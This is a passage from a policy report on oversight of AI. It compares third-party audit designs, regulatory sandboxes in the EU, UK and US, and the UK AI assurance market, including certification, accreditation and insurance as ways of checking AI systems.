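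Still, part of the design would work for frontier AI. A frontier audit contains many individual tests, such as 300 attempts to defeat a safeguard, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of them on the same version of the model. This would show whether the auditor had reported the results honestly, though not whether the tests were the right ones. The developer would have to keep that version and give the second team the same access as the first.

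Random assignment is harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors with similar skills, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and few organisations able to assess them. If there were three qualified assessors, a random draw would still stop a developer from choosing its favourite. But each assessor would know it was likely to be assigned the same developer again soon, and might hope to work for it in the meantime.

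*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a related experiment by the same economists, in which Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen plants. This had little effect on average pollution. The extra inspections were untargeted, whereas the regulator's ordinary ones already concentrated on the plants it suspected of being the worst. More auditing is therefore not automatically better, and a rule that gives every frontier developer the same number of audits a year could waste scarce assessors on the developers that need them least.

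### Audits that name a product

Researchers have also changed companies' behaviour without a legal mandate, by publishing test results for named products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. All three were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and much worse on darker-skinned women.

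Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test several months later and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions:

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error after the new version |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. Both error rates were close to those of the named companies in the first audit. This makes it more likely that the audit caused the named companies' improvement, because general progress in the technology should have helped all five. But this was not a randomised experiment, and Amazon and Kairos may have differed from the others in ways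 unrelated to the audit.

The improvement was also narrow. The companies knew which faces the researchers had used or could collect similar ones, so they could raise their scores on this test without making the software equally accurate everywhere. Better accuracy doesn't settle whether the police, for example, should use face-analysis software at all. The evidence may also be biased, because people are more likely to study and remember audits that got a response.

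Naming worked here because anyone could buy access to the product, the error was easy to understand, and the vendor could fix it with better training data. These conditions might also hold for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but they mostly do not hold for the most serious frontier risks, because outsiders cannot query an unreleased model or safely publish a method that defeats a biological-weapons safeguard.

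### Why some audits changed conduct

The audits that measurably changed behaviour differed from New York's in several ways at once:

| Audit | Who chose the auditor | Check on the auditor's work | Consequence of a bad result | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software, New York | Employer or vendor | City reviewed 32 companies and missed most problems | None under this law | None established |
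| Large platforms, EU | Platform | Regulator can read the reports | Company must respond; fines possible | None established |
| Factories, Gujarat, old system | Factory | Almost none | Closure possible, but auditors rarely reported violations | Widespread false reports |
| Factories, Gujarat, new system | Regulator, at random | Second team repeated some measurements | Closure possible | Honest reports and less pollution |
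| Face-analysis software | Researchers chose the companies | Other researchers could repeat the test | Bad publicity | Large fall in errors |

In both successful cases, the audited company had no say in who tested it. Independence alone cannot explain their success, since even an independent auditor in New York would have produced a number that nobody had to act on. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that exceeded a fixed limit, so an honest reading was useful. Even the face-analysis companies faced a clear standard, because no vendor wanted to defend software that misjudged one woman in three.

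By this comparison, the frontier audits that Illinois will require largely avoid New York's problem of self-exemption but share two weaknesses with Gujarat's old system. The developer picks its own auditor, and nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's tests. The auditor also judges the developer largely against the developer's own framework. If a Gujarati factory could have set its own soot limit, it could have passed an honest audit without installing a filter.

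California's proposed ASSURE Act would have the state assign evaluators, and the federal discussion draft would allow repeat audits, but neither combines both remedies with a clear limit on acceptable risk, which is the hardest part to write.

Researchers won't be able to test these designs the way the economists tested Gujarat's, because there are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups. Governments could still collect some useful evidence from the start by having a second team repeat part of every audit and by requiring developers to record what they changed after each finding. The rate at which the two teams disagree would show whether auditors are reporting honestly, and the developers' records would show whether audits lead to better safeguards. New York collected neither kind of record, which is one reason researchers had to reconstruct the effects of its law from whatever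 employers had left on their websites.

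## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, officials supervise a trial of a product before its launch. New York's officials, by contrast, saw hiring software only after employers had used it on applicants, if at all. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces sandboxes to a British scheme for financial start-ups that opened in 2016. Regulators have since set them up in transport, energy, telecommunications and health.

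### One name for two schemes

People use "sandbox" for two different arrangements. In supervised testing, the law still applies and the regulator helps the firm comply. In a waiver scheme, the government exempts a firm from a rule for a set period, partly to find out whether anyone needs the rule.

A start-up might develop software that reads brain scans and flags suspected strokes. In supervised testing, patients would keep all their legal protections, and the regulator would help the start-up work out what evidence of accuracy the law requires and how closely a doctor must check the results. In a waiver scheme, the regulator might let the software report scans with no doctor involved, even though the law normally requires one. Patients would then lose that protection, and their safety would depend on what the government put in its place.

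The EU now uses "sandbox" in both senses. The AI Act's sandboxes are for supervised testing. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in every field, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are not binding. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) argues that the Commission's September proposal for them was more ambitious than it looked, and calls it a "quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification".

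### One firm in an EU sandbox

The AI Act treats medical software like the stroke detector as high-risk. Before selling it, the start-up will have to show that it meets requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products, will assess the evidence. The start-up has never done this and doesn't know how much evidence will be enough.

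Article 57 of the Act sets out what a sandbox can offer (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* reproduces the text as amended in 2026). The practical details below come from the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), which it released for comment in December 2025, so the final rules may differ.

The start-up first applies to its national authority. Its product must not be on the market yet, or must be about to change substantially. The authority considers how novel the product is, whether the firm faces a real legal difficulty, and how much regulators could learn from the case. It has three months to decide, and the firm can appeal against a refusal. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to pay a fee.

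The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which lists the legal requirements they will examine, the trial's aims and end date, and the safeguards against likely risks. For the stroke detector, the plan might let two hospitals run the software for six months, with a radiologist reading every scan first so that treatment would not be delayed if the software missed a stroke.

During the trial, the authority tells the firm what it expects. It might advise that a warning on the screen does not count as human oversight and that a doctor must confirm each result. Because the scans are personal data, the data protection authority supervises how the firm handles them. If the trial reveals a significant risk to patients, the firm has to reduce it. If no fix works, the authority can suspend or end the trial, and must inform the EU's AI Office if it does.

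The firm can leave with written proof of the activities it completed, which it has to request, and an exit report on the results and lessons learned, which the authority must supply within two months under the draft rules. The notified body must still make its own assessment, but it must take both documents "positively into account" so that it can finish sooner. Under the Commission's draft, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that a product complies with the Act and does not count as approval. Customers could easily mistake it for approval if the firm advertised its software as "tested in a government sandbox".

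The exit report can be published only if both the firm and the authority agree, and even the Commission needs the firm's consent to read it. A firm whose trial went badly can therefore keep the full report private. The draft would let the authority publish key findings that are not confidential, and the Act requires the authority to publish its annual report or a summary of it.

Taking part also protects the firm from some penalties. If it follows the authority's advice on record-keeping in good faith, for example, and its records still fall short of the Act's requirements, the authorities cannot fine it for that. The same protection extends to data protection law if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the trial and gave guidance. This is much narrower than a waiver, because the firm has still broken the law. A firm that departs from the agreed plan loses the protection.

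The firm also remains liable for any harm it causes. If the software misses a stroke and the patient is left disabled, the patient can sue under the ordinary rules. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) notes criticism that this liability could deter developers from joining. It might, but the alternative would be to make patients bear the losses from an experiment the firm hopes to profit from.

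### Where the EU's sandboxes stand

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the member states' governments had wanted a later deadline of 2 December 2027.

That later date would have been awkward because the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, take effect the same day. Even the agreed date leaves little time. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to decide on an application, a maker of hiring software would hear back in early November 2027, a month before it has to comply. The stroke detector's maker has longer, because the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply only from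 August 2028.

Marcelin, citing Ahern (2025), *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reports that Spain had the only working sandbox among the 27 member states in August 2025. Five more countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans, which leaves one country unaccounted for. The Regulatory Review still counted one working sandbox in May 2026.

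The total depends partly on which schemes are counted. *Unlocking Innovation AI Regulatory Sandboxes Across the EU* also lists Denmark's as operational, but that sandbox focuses on data protection and did not yet cover the AI Act. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a German pilot and a series of EU-wide pilots planned for up to 90 uses of AI between October 2025 and June 2026.

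Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Its main published result is a set of guidelines on complying with the Act. The Spanish AI agency, AESIA, based them on the sandbox and issued them that December, when the EU's official technical standards were badly late. They can also help firms that never took part. The guidelines don't show whether the 12 systems became safer or reached the market sooner. Twelve volunteers would be too few to settle either question, and they were practising for duties that did not yet apply.

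Countries that build their sandboxes separately may also run them differently. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more money and staff than others, and that firms might choose the less stringent ones. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring the Commission to adopt common rules on applying to, taking part in and leaving a sandbox (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*). These rules can standardize the contents of an exit report, but a small authority may still lack staff who understand neural networks.

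The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to run its own EU-level sandbox. The sandbox would be open only to AI systems that the Office alone supervises, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model. Small and medium-sized firms would get priority, but few of them train general-purpose models, so most eligible products will probably belong to large companies.

Firms may also need sandboxes less than they did. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's official text, widens the right to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, subject to safeguards, according to its recitals. The makers of the stroke detector could now run a hospital trial this way. They wouldn't have to wait for a sandbox place, but would go without the authority's advice and the exit report.

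### Schemes that waive the rules

The British government has proposed a sandbox that is closer to a waiver. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the science and technology department, describes a scheme covering the whole economy in which ministers could suspend or modify specified regulations for a limited time. Each firm would hold a licence setting out its safeguards, and the Lab could end a trial at any point. If a trial went well, the government could make the change permanent for everyone through secondary legislation, which gets less parliamentary scrutiny than an Act.

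One of the department's examples resembles the stroke detector. British law requires a registered health professional to take responsibility for interpreting an X-ray or CT scan, so software can only assist. The Lab could let a well-tested system interpret scans by itself and measure the results.

The department intends to list "red lines", rules that the Lab could never relax, and expects them to include safety provisions, consumer protections, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. But the scan regulations in this example exist to keep patients safe. Either the Lab could never relax them, which makes the example impossible, or "safety provisions" means something narrower than a patient would assume.

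The Lab was still a proposal in mid-2026. A minister told the House of Lords in March that the government intended to introduce legislation, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Lord Holmes welcomed the idea but asked for a single AI bill covering all sectors instead of piecemeal laws. In a written answer on 5 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another minister still described what the Lab "would" do.

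US Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The White House's science and technology office would run the scheme, and AI developers could ask it to waive or modify federal regulations (Hendrix and Lennett, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, 2025). The agencies responsible for the rules would evaluate the requests, and Congress would receive regular reports (Akin, *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*, 2025).

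Applicants would have to explain the expected benefits, the foreseeable risks and how they would reduce those risks. They would also have to disclose publicly that they were in the sandbox and report any harm within 72 hours, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. A waiver would last up to two years, and the firm could renew it for a total of up to ten years.

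Supporters such as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, see the bill as a way to change policy where old regulations hinder new products (R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*). That argument is fair for a short trial with a decision at the end, but weaker for a ten-year waiver, which could outlast several generations of the technology and would give one firm a long advantage over competitors that still had to follow the rule. The measure was still a bill in January 2026, when *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) placed it in a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

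Two states, Utah and Texas, already have their own schemes. Under Utah's, which began in 2024, a firm can negotiate an agreement with the state's AI office that gives it time to correct a breach before any penalty, reduces fines, or sets other terms. In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health start-up whose software renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Texas's scheme took effect in January 2026 as part of a wider AI law. It allows longer trials than Utah's, but it cannot waive that law's prohibitions, such as the ban on systems designed to encourage self-harm.

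| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act | UK AI Growth Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it can relax | State rules and penalties, as the agreement specifies | State laws and regulations, except the AI law's own bans | Federal regulations | Regulations that Parliament specifies, outside the red lines |
| Time limit | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 12 | 36 months, with extensions for good cause | Two years at a time, ten in total | Limited, but not yet fixed |
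| Main safeguards | Limits on the scale of the trial; plan for monitoring risks | Quarterly reports; plan for reducing risks | Public disclosure; notice of harm within 72 hours | Licence conditions; Lab can end a trial at any time |
| Status | In force since 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Bill introduced September 2025 | Proposal |

Singapore uses the word "sandbox" for a third arrangement. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, matches companies deploying AI applications with specialist testing firms. It grew out of a pilot in which 17 such companies worked with 16 testers. Participants receive neither a waiver nor a licence. The aim is to learn how to test generative AI applications and turn the lessons into common methods, so the scheme is closer to the assurance industry than to the British and American waivers.

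### What the finance evidence measures

The best evidence that sandboxes achieve anything comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) compared the funding of start-ups before and after they entered the FCA's sandbox with that of similar firms over the same period. For example, if sandbox firms raised £1 million each before entry and £1.5 million after it, while the comparison firms went from £1 million to £1.3 million, the sandbox's apparent effect would be an increase of about 15%, the ratio of £1.5 million to £1.3 million.

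The economists found roughly the same in the real data. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to firms that did not enter, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

The FCA chose firms with new products that were ready to test, and investors might have backed those firms anyway. The economists reduced this problem by also comparing firms that entered early with firms that the FCA admitted later, since both had passed the same selection. Some doubt remains, because a firm may apply when its product is ready and it is about to look for money. Funding would then rise after entry even if the sandbox did nothing.

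DSIT promotes the AI Growth Lab with a far larger figure, anticipating that participating companies will receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox. If that means 6.6 times as much, a firm that would otherwise raise £1.3 million would raise about £8.6 million, compared with £1.5 million on the economists' estimate. The gap probably reflects which firms get into sandboxes more than the effect of taking part.

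The department also says sandboxes get products to market 40% faster, but elsewhere in the same document it attributes this figure to the FCA's whole innovation programme, which includes the sandbox. It uses the figure to support sandboxes that modify statutes, although the FCA can relax only its own rules, not Acts of Parliament. The finance evidence therefore comes mostly from supervised testing, and supports the EU's kind of sandbox better than the kind the department wants to build.

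None of these figures measures safety. Investors may put more money into a sandbox firm because the regulator's scrutiny improved its product, or because they expect the regulator to go easy on a company it has been helping. The funding data would look the same either way. The money might also come at the expense of equally good firms outside the sandbox, leaving total investment unchanged. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review worry that sandboxes create a façade of regulatory legitimacy without dealing with systemic risk, and a study of fundraising cannot show whether they are right.

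A study of whether sandboxes improve safety would follow products after launch and compare rates of complaints, losses or injuries between products that went through a sandbox and similar products that did not. The EU could collect some of this information, because national authorities must report incidents and lessons from their sandboxes every year. The authorities would also need to follow products after they leave the sandbox, which the Commission's draft makes optional.

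### Whether a frontier model fits

A sandbox plan describes a particular product, its purpose and an end date. The stroke detector fits such a plan, but a frontier model has no single purpose, as *Guardrails for growth* (British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) also notes. A regulator could supervise the model in a few of its uses, but it would learn little about the others from good results there.

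A supervised trial may also be too small to detect harms that would affect many people after release. Suppose 2,000 people use a new model in a trial and none of them comes to serious harm. By the same reasoning as for the 300 failed attacks on a safeguard, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Developers often release a model in many countries at once, and at that rate 150,000 out of 100 million users would be seriously harmed. The trial would reveal even less about deliberate misuse, because people who want to build a weapon won't do it in front of a regulator. Some of the most serious risks, such as the theft of a model or its misbehaviour inside the company, can also arise before any trial with users begins.

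Large developers also have little reason to apply for supervised testing. They can afford lawyers and talk to the AI Office directly. In California, a sandbox would have almost no rules to waive for them, because SB 53 sets no limit on what a model may do. In the EU, Article 57 covers only AI systems, so OpenAI could perhaps put a new version of ChatGPT into the AI Office's sandbox, but not the underlying model on its own.

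A waiver would be more attractive to them. DSIT says it would welcome applications from "global AI developers", and a company that wanted its chatbot to give regulated legal or medical advice could gain a great deal from a temporary exemption. But the exemption would be from the profession's rules, and the trial would test whether the chatbot is a competent adviser, not whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

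Defenders of sandboxes can reply that regulators learn from them. Officials who have watched a product in use are likely to write better rules than those who have only read about it. In Utah, for example, the state's AI office studied mental health chatbots as its first project, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law requiring them to disclose that they are not human and restricting the sale of users' data. Against the background of recent warnings about frontier AI, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole AI Act as a space for continual experiment and regulatory learning.

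Applications built on frontier models also suit sandboxes well, because they have a specific purpose and identifiable users. Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, which includes software, typically based on a large language model, that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The Airlock is also examining how developers can keep updating their models without endangering patients or repeating the full approval process every time.

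If a frontier developer replaces the model underneath a hospital's software a month after a sandbox trial, the exit report no longer describes the software in use. A sandbox could run the old and new versions on the same consultations and count the notes that got worse. The firm that makes the software may be too small to do this for every update, and the frontier developer has never seen the consultations. The results would be useful well beyond medicine.

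## The AI assurance industry

Few companies will ever get a place in a regulatory sandbox. A bank or hospital that wants outside evidence about an AI system usually has to buy that evidence from a consultant, testing firm or certifier, or ask its supplier for evidence the supplier has bought. Frontier developers are a small part of this market. Most customers want evidence about a product, often one that another company has built on a frontier model.

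### What the industry sells, and to whom

Suppose a bank wants to license a chatbot from a small software firm, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The chatbot will answer customers' questions and decide which loan applicants to pass on to a human adviser. The bank, or the software firm on its behalf, could buy several kinds of assurance:

| Service | What the bank would learn or gain | What it still wouldn't know |
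|---|---|---|
| Advice and training | Who in the bank is responsible for the chatbot, and what rules staff should follow | Whether the chatbot works |
| Technical testing | How often it gives wrong answers, and how easily a user can make it misbehave | How it will behave after the next update |
| Bias audit | Whether it passes on men and women, for example, at different rates | Whether its answers are accurate |
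| Management-system certification | That the software firm has an organised way of governing its AI | How well this particular chatbot performs |
| Monitoring tools | When the chatbot's answers start to change or complaints rise | Failures that the tool doesn't measure |

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government's first study of the market, sorts suppliers' products into two main groups: technical tools for assessing AI systems, and services that provide advice, training and help with procedures. Larger suppliers tend to audit a system's whole life cycle and give tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tend towards lighter reviews of how the customer governs its AI. The specialist firms mainly serve customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where outside checks were already routine.

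Most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation, and they know some services much better than others. In the study's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Red teaming, the least familiar of these services, is one of the main ways to test a frontier model's safeguards and the most important of them for severe risks.

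In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the British technology trade association techUK, Buckley (2026) notes that most operators of energy, water and transport systems buy their AI instead of building it. She wants them to treat each purchase as a checkpoint and to replace one-off assessments with continuous monitoring.

### The chain behind a certificate

The software firm might answer the bank's questions with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to assess risks, control changes and correct mistakes. Certifying management systems is an established business. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* describes more than 30 years of counting these certificates, which also cover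 subjects such as product quality and information security.

To get the certificate, the firm first sets up its management system and decides which products and departments the system will cover. It then hires a certifier, whose auditors read the firm's policies, interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the policies. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

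The bank must then decide whether to trust the certifier. A national accreditation body, such as the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), can examine whether a certifier is competent and impartial. In July 2026, for example, the American accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify organisations against an international standard for AI governance (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Accreditation is voluntary, so the bank should check that the certifier has it.

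The accreditation body therefore checks the certifier, the certifier checks the software firm's management, and the firm checks its own chatbot, which no one outside the firm has to test.

Suprema, a South Korean company whose devices unlock doors by recognising faces and fingerprints, obtained the certificate in 2026. In *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the auditor examined the company's policies, lines of accountability, risk controls and oversight. He explains that the standard covers how an organisation governs AI, not how well any one product performs. A hospital that installs one of these devices therefore cannot learn from the certificate how often the device admits someone without authorisation.

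The same is true of frontier models. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025 and four months later released Claude Opus 4, which it thought might need extra safeguards to keep it from helping with biological weapons. The release was compatible with the certification because a well-run company can build a dangerous model, and the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

The certificate is still useful because it should rule out a firm that keeps no record of changes to its products or has nobody in charge of handling incidents. Such a firm would be more likely to miss a serious fault. The bank should also check the certificate's stated scope, because it may cover a different product instead of the chatbot.

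### Who counts as a firm

Britain has the best-measured assurance market. DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to study it, apparently under a £159,725 contract that ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and appears on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2023). The consultancy estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed about 12,600 people. Together they produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what they sold minus the cost of the goods and services they bought in. The 524 firms comprised:

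- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services
- 84 specialist assurance companies
- 33 "in-house adopters", which appear to assure the AI they use themselves.

Only about one firm in six specialises in assurance. These specialists are mostly small, and they contributed £360 million, a little over a third of the total. The largest group of firms also makes AI, so much of the industry may be developers checking their own or their customers' systems. The count excludes charities, universities and research institutes, so it omits the nonprofits that evaluate frontier models.

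The number of firms depends heavily on the definition used. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives 524 companies in its foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" a few paragraphs later, without explaining how the two figures are related. The industry's monetary value is harder to measure than the number of firms. Nearly all of a specialist's work is assurance, but the £1.01 billion figure also depends on estimates of how much of a developer's or large consultancy's work qualifies.

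DSIT's claim that the industry is growing rapidly also needs caution. An earlier government survey of the AI sector found 17 specialists, compared with 84 in the later study. Some of the increase may be real, but a study devoted to assurance would also find firms that a general survey had missed.

### Two forecasts for 2035

The government has published two forecasts of the market's size in 2035, £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion. If g is the yearly growth rate, a market worth £1.01 billion in 2024 will be worth

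1.01 × (1 + g)^11

billion pounds in 2035. Reaching £6.53 billion takes growth of about 18.5% a year, and reaching £18.8 billion takes about 30%.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains that the lower figure assumes the market will grow at a similar rate to the previous five years, even if many of its current problems persist. The minister's foreword to the DSIT study instead describes the figure as one the market could exceed "if action is taken". Someone who read only the foreword would credit government policy with growth that the economists expected anyway.

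The higher figure comes from the 2025 roadmap, which makes it conditional on removing barriers to AI adoption in general. That condition makes sense, because companies need assurance only for AI they use. But the roadmap doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Neither forecast measures the quality of assurance, since gross value added would also rise if customers paid twice as much for the same superficial audits.

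### Why poor assurance can survive

Frontier Economics identifies four market failures: customers know less than suppliers, benefits go to people who don't pay, the future of the AI market is uncertain, and companies fail to coordinate.

The bank cannot easily tell a good audit from a bad one. Suppose a thorough audit of the chatbot costs £100,000 to produce and is worth £120,000 to the bank, while a superficial one costs £10,000 and is worth £20,000. If the bank can't distinguish them and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most £70,000, the average of the two values. The thorough auditor would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for bad used cars. Certification and accreditation are meant to help buyers identify good suppliers.

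Even a bank that could judge the quality of audits would buy too little assurance. If an audit costs £60,000 and saves the bank £50,000 in expected losses, the bank will refuse it, although the audit might also spare customers £200,000 of harm. This gap between private and public benefit is extreme for catastrophic risks, because almost all the victims would be outside the company that declined the audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a study of the profession written with CDT, covers both market incentives and regulation. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, it suggests that policymakers could subsidise the uptake of certification.

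Because standards are unsettled, an auditor and a customer may disagree on what "fair" or "safe" means, and a supplier that invests in one method may find that regulators later prefer another. Some existing methods are also bad. DSIT cites a review by the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used measurements that could themselves cause harm.

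Assessors also lack access. The bank's auditor can question the chatbot but cannot see how the frontier developer trained the model underneath it, and the software firm probably can't either. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, a blog post from a company in the market, acknowledges that developers fear leaks of trade secrets and models and already have their own testing teams. DSIT thinks developers' better access may explain why they are the largest group of suppliers. But members of the public in its focus groups would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer.

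The problems are similar in defence. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* summarises a 2026 study from the Alan Turing Institute, which found that customers were confused about what suppliers offered and that suppliers lacked information, skills and long-term funding.

### Britain's plan to start with people

The UK government's roadmap, published on 3 September 2025, considered three ways to help customers recognise good assurance:

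| Option | What earns recognition | Expected benefit | Obstacle in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and conduct | Customers can see that a supplier employs competent people | No settled list of skills, and few suitable courses |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different suppliers do the same job in a consistent way | Methods still changing; approval slow and expensive for small firms |
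| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | A mark of quality that other countries may accept | Few standards against which to judge firms |

The government chose to begin with the people who carry out assurance, because a skilled auditor can change methods as the technology changes. Certifying a process requires agreement on the right process, and the roadmap warns that a certificate might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. Process certification would also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products, approval takes six months to a year on average, by which time a supplier may have replaced the model it wanted to test. Accreditation also needs an agreed standard. UKAS was running a pilot for certifiers that use ISO/IEC 42001, but most assurance services had no equivalent standard.

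This reasoning is persuasive about competence but less so about independence. A qualified auditor still works for a firm that the client can drop after a harsh report. A professional register would give her more personal reason to be honest, since she could be removed from it for dishonesty. But if registration is voluntary, she could keep working without it, and her firm would still fear losing the client.

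The government thought it was too early to regulate even individual practitioners as a profession. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that suppliers mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. The roadmap therefore asked a consortium to first develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients. Formal certification would come later, probably starting with auditors.

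The consortium began work nine months later, in June 2026, for an initial one-year term (BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the other members include UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the British Standards Institution, which itself sells testing and certification. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds recommendations on data standards and a longer-term plan for the profession to the original list of tasks. BCS also expects the code of ethics to come with a registration process.

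On 30 November 2026, Buckley said delivery of the roadmap was "well underway". She cited the consortium's work and the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, but no finished code or skills framework. The work was then less than halfway through its first year. Buckley is not an independent observer, because her employer, techUK, leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

The roadmap's other main promise was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which would open for applications in spring 2026. As late as July, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) described it as money for research, pilot projects and prototypes. Most of the money may already be committed to NPL's new centre. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund, and the government's procurement site, Find a Tender, shows that NPL received a contract for it worth £10.5 million before tax, without competition.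 If the contract comes out of the fund, about £500,000 would be left for everyone else. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions "future funding and support opportunities", so some of the £10.5 million may reach smaller companies through the centre.

Spending the money on measurement is defensible, because certified auditors will not agree on whether a chatbot is safe without a reliable way to measure what it does. But the contract runs until March 2030, and the auditors that Illinois law requires from 2028 will need usable methods sooner.

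### Insurers as a source of demand

An insurer has more reason than other customers to care about an audit's quality, because it pays if the audit misses something. Suppose the bank's chatbot has a 4% chance each year of causing a £1 million claim. The insurer must charge at least £40,000 to cover its expected loss. If a sound audit and the repairs that follow would halve the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by up to £20,000, which is more than the cost of a £15,000 audit. The insurer could also refuse to cover the chatbot without an audit.

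American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, which has tested electrical equipment since the 1890s. Insurers have now started to consider AI assurance when deciding whom to cover, and investors ask for it before investing in a company, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

The AI Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, has built its business on this idea. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers areas including security, reliability and data protection. Independent auditors assess an agent against the standard, and the results help determine the terms of insurance against the agent's failures. A customer worried about an agent can then get both a certificate and a promise of compensation.

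An insurer loses money as soon as a fault it overlooked causes a valid claim, whereas an auditor's mistakes may never come to light. This incentive to find faults is weaker when the company that sets the standard and sells the policy passes most of the risk to another insurer.

For everyday failures, such as a chatbot that promises customers refunds they are not owed, insurers will accumulate claims and learn which tests predict them. They cannot do the same for catastrophes. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for four years without causing one. By the reasoning used earlier for failed attacks on a safeguard, 20 company-years with no catastrophe are compatible with a true risk of up to about 14% a year. The expected cost of a $1 billion catastrophe could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $140 million a year. Even that range assumes new models are no more dangerous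 than the old ones.

If an insurer can't tell where a developer falls in this range, it can't calculate a fair discount for an audit. It may refuse cover or charge for the worst case. It may also cap its payout, which leaves it little reason to demand safeguards against losses above the cap. Many losses could also occur at once, since a single flaw in a popular frontier model might affect thousands of insured products on the same day.

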